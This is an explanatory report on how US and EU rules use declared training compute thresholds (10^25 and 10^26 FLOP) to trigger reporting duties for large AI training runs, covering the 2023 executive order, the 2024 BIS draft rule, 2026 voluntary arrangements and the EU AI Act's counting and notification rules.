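# Regulatory duties to report large AI training runs and declared training compute

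## What training compute is and why laws count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used this number to decide which developers must give information to a regulator. Lawyers and policy researchers call the cutoff a compute threshold. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set the first one at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, and California and New York use 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The European Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model producing text, images or video is general-purpose, meaning useful for many tasks. In most cases, the developer counts the operations and declares the total.

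### What happens in a training run

A model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern, called an architecture. The parameters start out roughly random. To train a language model, developers collect a huge amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training software feeds the model a batch of this text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software compares these predictions with the actual next tokens, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have made the predictions more accurate, and adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction.

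That is one training step. A training run repeats the step, usually with new text each time, and often does so hundreds of thousands of times on thousands of chips at once. The total arithmetic grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text, so doubling both roughly quadruples the training compute.

Developers train models in stages, starting with pretraining, which is the prediction exercise just described. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that models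 learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things.

Definitions differ on which of these stages to count. According to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates conventionally cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and later post-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should count only pretraining. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recounting the compute each time would be a burden.

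Lawmakers mostly chose the wider count. A recital of the AI Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The narrow count is also less useful now, because developers get much more of their progress from post-training than they did in 2024. Readers of a published figure need to check which stages it covers. In December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of its recent models had used no more than 10^26 operations, but only a follow-up on social media made clear that this included post-training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

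### A count of operations, and how large the counts are

The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A floating-point number is the form in which computers store numbers with a decimal point, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two such numbers. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared it to typing two numbers into a calculator, in SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*

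The similar abbreviation FLOP/s, or FLOPS, measures a chip's performance as the number of operations it can do per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison FLOP/s is the speedometer reading. Multiplying speed by time gives the number of operations. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second and so performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Some authors use the petaFLOPS-day, which looks like a unit of speed but is a count of operations. It is the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations per second for 24 hours, or 86,400 petaFLOP (*AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

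People sometimes confuse total training compute with computing speed. A SecurityWeek article, which ABC News also ran in 2024 under the same title, said developers had to report models trained on 10^26 operations "per second". The executive order's threshold was the total number of operations over the whole of training. Performing 10^26 operations every second would take about 320 billion A100 chips. The mistake is understandable because the same order had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters that did use a speed.

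One A100 chip running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 FLOP. A training run of 10^23 FLOP would therefore take ten such chips a year, a run of 10^25 would take a thousand, and a run of 10^26 would take ten thousand. In practice, chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for each other. Engineers call the fraction of full speed that a run achieves its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, each of these runs would need 2.5 times as many chips to finish in a year.

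### Loss, logs and checkpoints

Loss is the model's average prediction error, and lower is better. The software takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the negative logarithm of it, and averages over many tokens, as a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning explains. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one in ten the loss would be 2.30. (Some researchers quote perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale: 2 and 10 in these examples.)

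A training log is the software's running record of the step number, the data processed, the loss, the time each step took, the chips in use, and any restarts. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, recorded the loss at every step and smoothed it over a window of about a thousand steps, because single readings jump around. The result is a loss curve, which in a healthy run falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

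A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that if hardware fails, they lose hours of work rather than the whole run. Someone who has a checkpoint, the training data and the settings can resume training from that point.

### The case for a compute threshold in 2024

In 2023 and 2024, regulators wanted to closely examine, before release, the few models that might do serious harm. Testing a model's capabilities is the direct way to identify such models, but it requires a finished model, and testers had no agreed method. Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available substitute. Their paper is a good record of the reasoning at the time, and it claims less for compute than some critics supposed.

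The argument for counting training compute starts from scaling laws, a pattern measured across many models in which loss falls fairly smoothly and predictably as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, partly because people can misuse a capable model for worse things and partly because more people will come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler stressed that none of these links is perfect and called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The link from loss to capability can be abrupt. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2×10^22 FLOP, when scores rose well above chance. Supporters of thresholds saw such jumps as a further reason to examine the largest models, since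 nobody could be sure in advance what the next one would do.

Training compute is also a practical measure, because a developer can calculate it as a single number, at little expense, from the model's design or the use of its chips. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that there was no standard method in 2024, but they thought the details hardly mattered because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for models far above or below the reporting threshold, but the choice of method can decide whether a developer has to report a model just under it.

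Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, because they carefully plan large runs, which tie up tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. Regulators can therefore use compute to impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model's parameters against theft, while a capability test would come too late to trigger them.

Cost was the argument with the most political weight because it addressed the worry about small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million, counting only chip rental for the final run. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) gives almost the same figure for the larger run, $69 million, based on 34.7 million hours on H100 chips at $2 an hour. Startups and university laboratories could not afford such sums, so a threshold that high did not affect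 them, even without a special exemption.

This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, though. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, a 10^26 run will cost as much after seven years as a 10^25 run did at the start. They conclude that regulators would have to keep revising the threshold. They see reasons to raise it, to spare smaller firms, and reasons to lower it, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.

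They also argued that a developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but cannot easily cut training compute without weakening the model. They added that the companies that own the chips could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. In 2024 this kind of outside check was a proposal, and no regulator had such a system running.

Heim and Koessler therefore concluded that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". Because it is easy to measure but crude, they argued, it should trigger light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and the test results should determine whether more demanding duties follow. They pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies very large online platforms by their number of users (45 million a month) and then requires those platforms to assess their risks.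 They thought most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

A compute threshold used as a filter doesn't forbid training runs of any size, but some opponents at the time argued as if it did. SecurityWeek reported that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to take 10^26 FLOP. His objection applies only to heavy duties that might follow from crossing the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's first attempt at such a law, defended 10^26 as a way to exclude existing models that tests had already shown to be harmless enough. No publicly available model had reached that threshold then.

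The more serious criticism was that compute is a poor sign of capability, and it has grown stronger since. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Support for using compute as a filter is now more qualified. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an easy first screen. *Beyond Training* (2026) still finds them useful for that purpose, but not for governing what happens to a model after training.

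### Three questions about a declared number

A filter based on training compute works only if the compute figure is reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU and the other jurisdictions it examined rely on figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Checking a figure can mean several different things, and evidence that settles one of them can be useless for another.

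A developer can declare the wrong training compute without being dishonest. Suppose a developer in California declares 9×10^25 FLOP for a new model, just under the state's threshold, having calculated the figure from chip time and an assumed utilisation of 40%. If the chips actually achieved 50%, the true total is about 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The model's design, the training log and the checkpoints are all evidence of the true total.

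Even a flawless log of a declared training run does not show whether the developer declared every run. The company might have trained another model in a different data centre. To rule that out, an inspector would need to know how the company used all its chips, including rented ones, over the whole period. Researchers call this compute accounting, and it requires records from hardware and data centres more than training records.

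Even with an exact figure for training compute, a regulator cannot tell from that figure alone what a model can do, because a count of operations contains no information about the quality of the data or the algorithms. This limitation matters if officials take a low figure as a reason not to examine a model, though not for deciding who has to file a report under the law as written.

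## The United States duty to report training runs, from 2023 to 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave AI-related tasks to much of the federal government. Section 4.2 introduced the 10^26 threshold and directed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports from AI developers within 90 days. The order lasted less than fifteen months. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor President Trump has replaced the duty, and no federal rule requires developers to report training runs to the government.

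The old scheme is still worth studying because the Commerce Department got as far as drafting a detailed rule, with dates, deadlines and definitions. The draft shows how much a reporting duty can leave unchecked.

### Who had to report, and on what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. It used this term for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Because a company can't know before training whether a model will fit that description, the order set a simpler test of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. Counting integer operations (arithmetic on whole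 numbers) as well as floating-point ones meant that a developer could not get under the threshold by switching number formats.

These companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training activities and how they protected the training process from intruders. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they guarded them, since anyone who steals the weights has the model.

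Finally, companies were to report the results of red-team tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In these tests, people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any results they had on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

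Training compute determined who had to report, but the order did not specifically require companies to state the figure. A company over the threshold in effect declared "more than 10^26". A company that believed it was under the threshold declared nothing, so an official would have had no document from which to start checking its arithmetic.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. Reaching it would cost about $70,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used for larger runs, so the duty could also cover universities and startups, which compute thresholds are usually said to spare.

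The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models.

### What a reportable cluster could do

The order defined a large cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Reaching that maximum would take about 320,000 A100 chips at their official speed.

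Dividing the model threshold by the cluster threshold gives the time such a cluster would need for a reportable run:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That assumes full speed. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so the same cluster could complete about a dozen such runs in a year. Knowing that a cluster exists therefore gives only a high upper limit on what its owner could have trained there, and the owner may have used it mostly to serve customers.

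Clusters below the reporting threshold could also train reportable models. One with a maximum of 3×10^19 operations per second, under a third of the threshold, would finish a 10^26-operation run in about 96 days at 40% utilisation. Its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The cluster duty did not help to detect reportable biological models, because 32 A100 chips at full speed could reach the 10^23-operation threshold for those models in under four months.

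### The survey and the proposed rule of 2024

The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The answers were confidential.

In September 2024 BIS proposed replacing this single survey with permanent, regular reporting. The draft (Federal Register, 2024) covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and it estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

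A company would email BIS every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A notice due on April 15 would include runs and acquisitions planned until October 15. The government could have known about a run on a cluster of the size just described months before training started.

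The first email would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification, though it could ask for longer to respond to those requests. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

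Under the proposed rule, BIS's questions had to address the subjects in the executive order but "may not be limited to" them. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), a lawyer's account of the proposal, describes this as the proposal's most important feature because it would have let BIS change its questions as the technology changed. BIS could have asked for a compute total, the chip hours behind it, or an extract from the training log without writing a new rule. Companies could not have known in advance which of these records they would need. OpenAI asked BIS to limit its requests to standardised information relevant to national security.

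The draft included a useful instruction to count a multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Without it, a developer could count each as one and report about half as much compute for the same work.

The proposed BIS rule was less clear about which training counted toward the threshold. It defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but the threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and BIS did not explain whether to add successive runs together. For example, a developer that used 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning would have used 1.1×10^26 in total, but could have argued that neither run crossed the 10^26 threshold.

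BIS also changed the definition of a large cluster. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, which would have brought in clusters spread over several sites. It also raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but specified that owners should calculate this "without sparsity". Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers advertise a higher speed for that mode, often twice the ordinary one. Without that instruction, owners of identical clusters could have reported figures that differed by a factor of two.

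Biological models disappeared from the draft's reporting requirement. BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

### How BIS could have checked the answers

The draft gave BIS very few ways to check whether an answer was true. BIS staff could send back an incomplete response and ask for clarification, but a complete response could still be false. The draft included no schedule of inspections, no requirement to submit training logs, and no method for comparing a declared run with chip records.

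Companies did have a reason to be careful because, according to Bullock, the rule would have carried civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance, unlike developers' earlier voluntary promises. In explaining its authority, BIS also quoted the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Those powers might have been enough to investigate a company already under suspicion, but the draft rule did not set up routine checks using them.

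A company that wrongly concluded it was under the threshold would have been hardest to catch, because BIS would send its questions only after receiving a notice. The cluster reports could have helped BIS find such a company. If a company reported a cluster of 10^20 operations per second but no large training run for a year, BIS could have asked how it had used the machines. The draft did not require this check, which would also have missed runs on clusters too small to report.

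### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies, and no statute mentioned reports on AI training. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The section allows the president to collect information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

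Critics, including several prominent Republicans, objected that the government was using emergency powers in peacetime to supervise a civilian industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made this argument in its comment on the draft. Past practice gave the critics some support, since earlier surveys under section 705 had mostly been single assessments of one industry, each ending in a report, while BIS now wanted information every quarter with no end date. When President George H.W. Bush, also a Republican, signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that peacetime surveys of this kind would intrude inappropriately on the people who own and work in American businesses.

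Bullock replied that this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one. Section 705 is broadly worded, and the Act does not limit surveys to a single occasion. Congress had also widened the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy production and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes well outside weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

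BIS itself argued more narrowly that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. This justifies questions about planned training and stolen weights fairly well, but it justifies tests of self-replication less well, because they concern danger to the public more than military supply. BIS tied those tests to defence by arguing that the country had to prepare for adversaries using such models.

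The reply seems to me the stronger argument on the text of the statute, and the companies with the best standing to sue showed little interest in suing. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and careful handling of sensitive information, but neither it nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself. The duty's main weakness was political, because it rested on one president's order and the next president could end it. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect and named a change of administration as the main way it could fail.

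### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The Commerce Department had not finished its rule by then, and the quarterly notices never became mandatory. The January 2024 survey seems to have been the only time companies had to respond under the scheme.

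The Defense Production Act remained in force after the order was revoked, so the Commerce Department could in principle have started again under it. The new administration had no interest in doing so and took a voluntary approach instead.

### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, does not use a compute threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

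A model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore be covered if it did well enough on the tests. But the tests require a working model, whereas the 2024 draft would have required notice while the training run was still being planned. The June order also rules out reading its framework as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. That clause would not forbid a duty to report, which is neither of those, but the framework does not create such a duty.

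According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The group also says the government used export controls in June to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The government can evidently act against a particular model without a general duty on developers to report their training, but it lacks a regular source of information about runs it has not already noticed.

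On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Their commitments include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as an invitation for companies to police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

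The promises now have deadlines. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor with access to training records could check a compute figure much more thoroughly than BIS could have by email. Whether any auditor does so will depend on those standards and the contracts. A company that refused such a check would still not be breaking a federal reporting law.

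### Bills and proposals before Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to make some disclosure compulsory. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* described a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the largest models to publish certain information about how they train them. A bipartisan House draft, reported in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. This ban would affect reporting considerably, because state laws are now the main source of binding duties on developers in the United States.

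In September, Senate negotiators considered a stronger measure that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also have allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Later that month, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

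Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's article from that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports the main complaints, which were that outside evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

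None of these texts has become law. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signatories complained that the leading companies' recent transparency commitments were "only voluntary" and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Technology groups are already appealing to that Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majority. In *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, Dille (2026) reported one such appeal in November.

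Americans for Responsible Innovation has also made the proposal closest to the old BIS scheme, though it would require different information. The group's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company with one such model would have to file even if all its other models fall below the threshold. The group calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants regulators to revise the threshold regularly, then eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

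The quarterly filings would cover how far a developer has automated its own AI research. The group worries that AI systems that help build their successors could speed up progress faster than regulators can revise their standards. In October it proposed requiring developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own technology to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) linked the proposal's timing to the work of a new White House task force on AI under Jay Clayton. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that recent transparency mandates do not focus on signs of automated AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

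The August blueprint favors measurements that an auditor can check over a company's own estimates. Its main example is the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Suppose a developer used 5×10^26 operations on research in one quarter, and autonomous AI agents accounted for 10^26 of them. The developer would report 20%. To check that figure, an examiner would need to know how much compute all the research used and which jobs ran without human direction. The training total for a finished model doesn't include this information.

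The blueprint also goes further than BIS did on enforcement. Developers would have to keep internal records, which examiners could access if a filing looked doubtful. Companies would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the records, but not for mistakes they found and corrected in good faith. A company would also have to tell the government within four business days of discovering that its research had become significantly more automated between quarterly filings.

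## What the European Union requires above 10^25 FLOP

The European Union has a binding reporting duty of the kind the United States dropped in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or when the company learns that it will, and must state the figure. The Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand information, examine models and fine companies.

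The duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and offers it in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges. Companies based outside the EU have the same duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission intends to base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

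The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The American draft rule of 2024 covered training runs regardless of what the company did with the resulting model. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and kept it in its own laboratory would have had to report it under that draft, but might have nothing to report in the EU.

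### The presumption of high-impact capability

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack.

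The legal test is therefore capability, and training compute is evidence that the provider can try to rebut. The Commission says in its guidelines that what counts as "most advanced" will change as models improve. The threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it, so as the best models improve, a provider whose model is just above it can argue more strongly that the model is not among them.

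According to the guidelines, however, only crossing the compute threshold obliges a model's original developer to notify the Commission, unless the Commission adopts further benchmarks. A developer that matched the best models with 8×10^24 FLOP would not have to notify it. The Commission could still classify the model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, but it would first have to learn about the model some other way.

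### When and what a provider must notify

Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after a model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main pretraining run starts, and they must notify if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, they must track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total is going to cross the threshold.

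Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examined when a developer could reasonably know how much compute a training run will use. The Commission's research centre published their study, but the views are their own. They estimate that a developer chooses a model's architecture one to three months before training, when compute estimates are still quite uncertain. A developer typically commits its chips between a few days and two weeks before training starts, and can then estimate the total compute with high confidence.

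A company that made this commitment one week before training could notify the Commission a week into the run and still meet the two-week limit, if officials accepted that it had not delayed. That could be months later than under the American draft. Erben and colleagues suggested three submissions: one when the company settles its chip allocation, one after training, and one when the model is final.

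The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures (the guidelines use 2.3×10^25 FLOP as an example) and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues had recommended that providers also report the expected length of training, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, so that officials could redo the calculation. The guidelines do not list these items, although a provider would struggle to explain its method without some of them.

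### How a provider can contest the classification

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should submit test results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and its likely capabilities. A provider cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission treats those measures as ways to manage a risk that still exists.

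Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has been subject to the full rules since the model met the legal condition. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to be substantially wrong or incomplete.

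This procedure lets a provider openly seek to avoid classification for a model that was expensive to train but is unremarkable. It is harder to use before training, when the provider can offer only forecasts. A provider that crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still classify the model.

### Which operations count

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, so a developer has to add its pretraining and later training together. The American draft left open whether developers had to do this. The guidelines' general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they give examples of compute that counts and compute that does not.

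| Computing work | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other work that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
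| Tests and red-teaming that do not improve the model | No |
| Research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one's outputs | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

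Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 2×10^24 for fine-tuning and 2×10^24 for generating private synthetic data. The total is 1.1×10^25, so the developer must notify. Without the synthetic data, the total would be 9×10^24, which is below the threshold. If the developer kept one sample in ten and counted only the compute for those, the total would be 9.2×10^24, also below the threshold. The Commission rules out this second method with an example. When a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

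This makes a declaration harder to check. The log of the main training run would cover the 7×10^24 FLOP of pretraining, but the developer may have generated the data months earlier, with different chips and software. An inspector would need records of that work too.

Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so that the rules would treat a company that makes its own data like one that buys it. The Commission counts this compute unless the data is public, so on its face the rule also covers private data that a company buys. The buyer may not know how much compute the seller used and would then have to estimate it. A developer could also remove data generation from its total by publishing the data.

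The exclusion for distillation may matter more. A developer could spend 5×10^25 FLOP on a large model, use its outputs to train a smaller one, and leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total. It would still have to count the compute used to generate those outputs if they were private.

All operations count equally, regardless of numerical precision. A developer that switches to a less precise format can run more operations per second on the same chips, but each one still counts in full. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, the Commission uses a narrower count that includes only compute directly contributing to parameter updates.

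The Commission also counts compute used to develop a model after release, because it treats everything the provider does to develop the model from the large pretraining run onward as work on the same model. A provider that released a model at 9×10^24 FLOP and then used another 2×10^24 to improve it would have to notify. A provider might dispute this reading, since it goes somewhat beyond the Act's recital on cumulative compute, which refers to work "prior to deployment".

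### The 30% margin

Providers may choose their own method of estimating compute. The guidelines describe one based on the chips used and another based on the model's design. The estimate must be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider should document its assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin is wide compared with the precision implied by the two significant figures in a notification. If a developer declares 2.3×10^25 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from about 1.6×10^25 to 3.0×10^25. A model estimated to be below the threshold could also be above it, since an estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true total of 1.04×10^25. In the earlier California example, the developer assumed 40% utilisation when the chips achieved 50%, so the true total was 25% higher than the declared figure. The EU margin would cover that error.

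The legal threshold remains 10^25 FLOP, not 1.3×10^25, even though estimates may be off by 30%. The presumption applies to the compute a provider actually used, which the provider must keep monitoring. The Commission's example of an estimate that needs some tolerance is one made before training is complete, so the margin is easier to justify for an honest forecast than for a final total that the provider could have measured. Still, a discrepancy of less than 30% in a declaration is weak evidence that the provider broke the rules.

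### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk, so does the modified version, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold for now.

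If the company modifying a model does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 6×10^25 FLOP and its developer disclosed this, another company could use up to 2×10^25 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider. If the developer kept the figure secret and the other company could not estimate it, the limit would be a sixth of that. Downstream companies therefore have a practical interest in knowing the original's training compute, but the Act does not require anyone to tell them.

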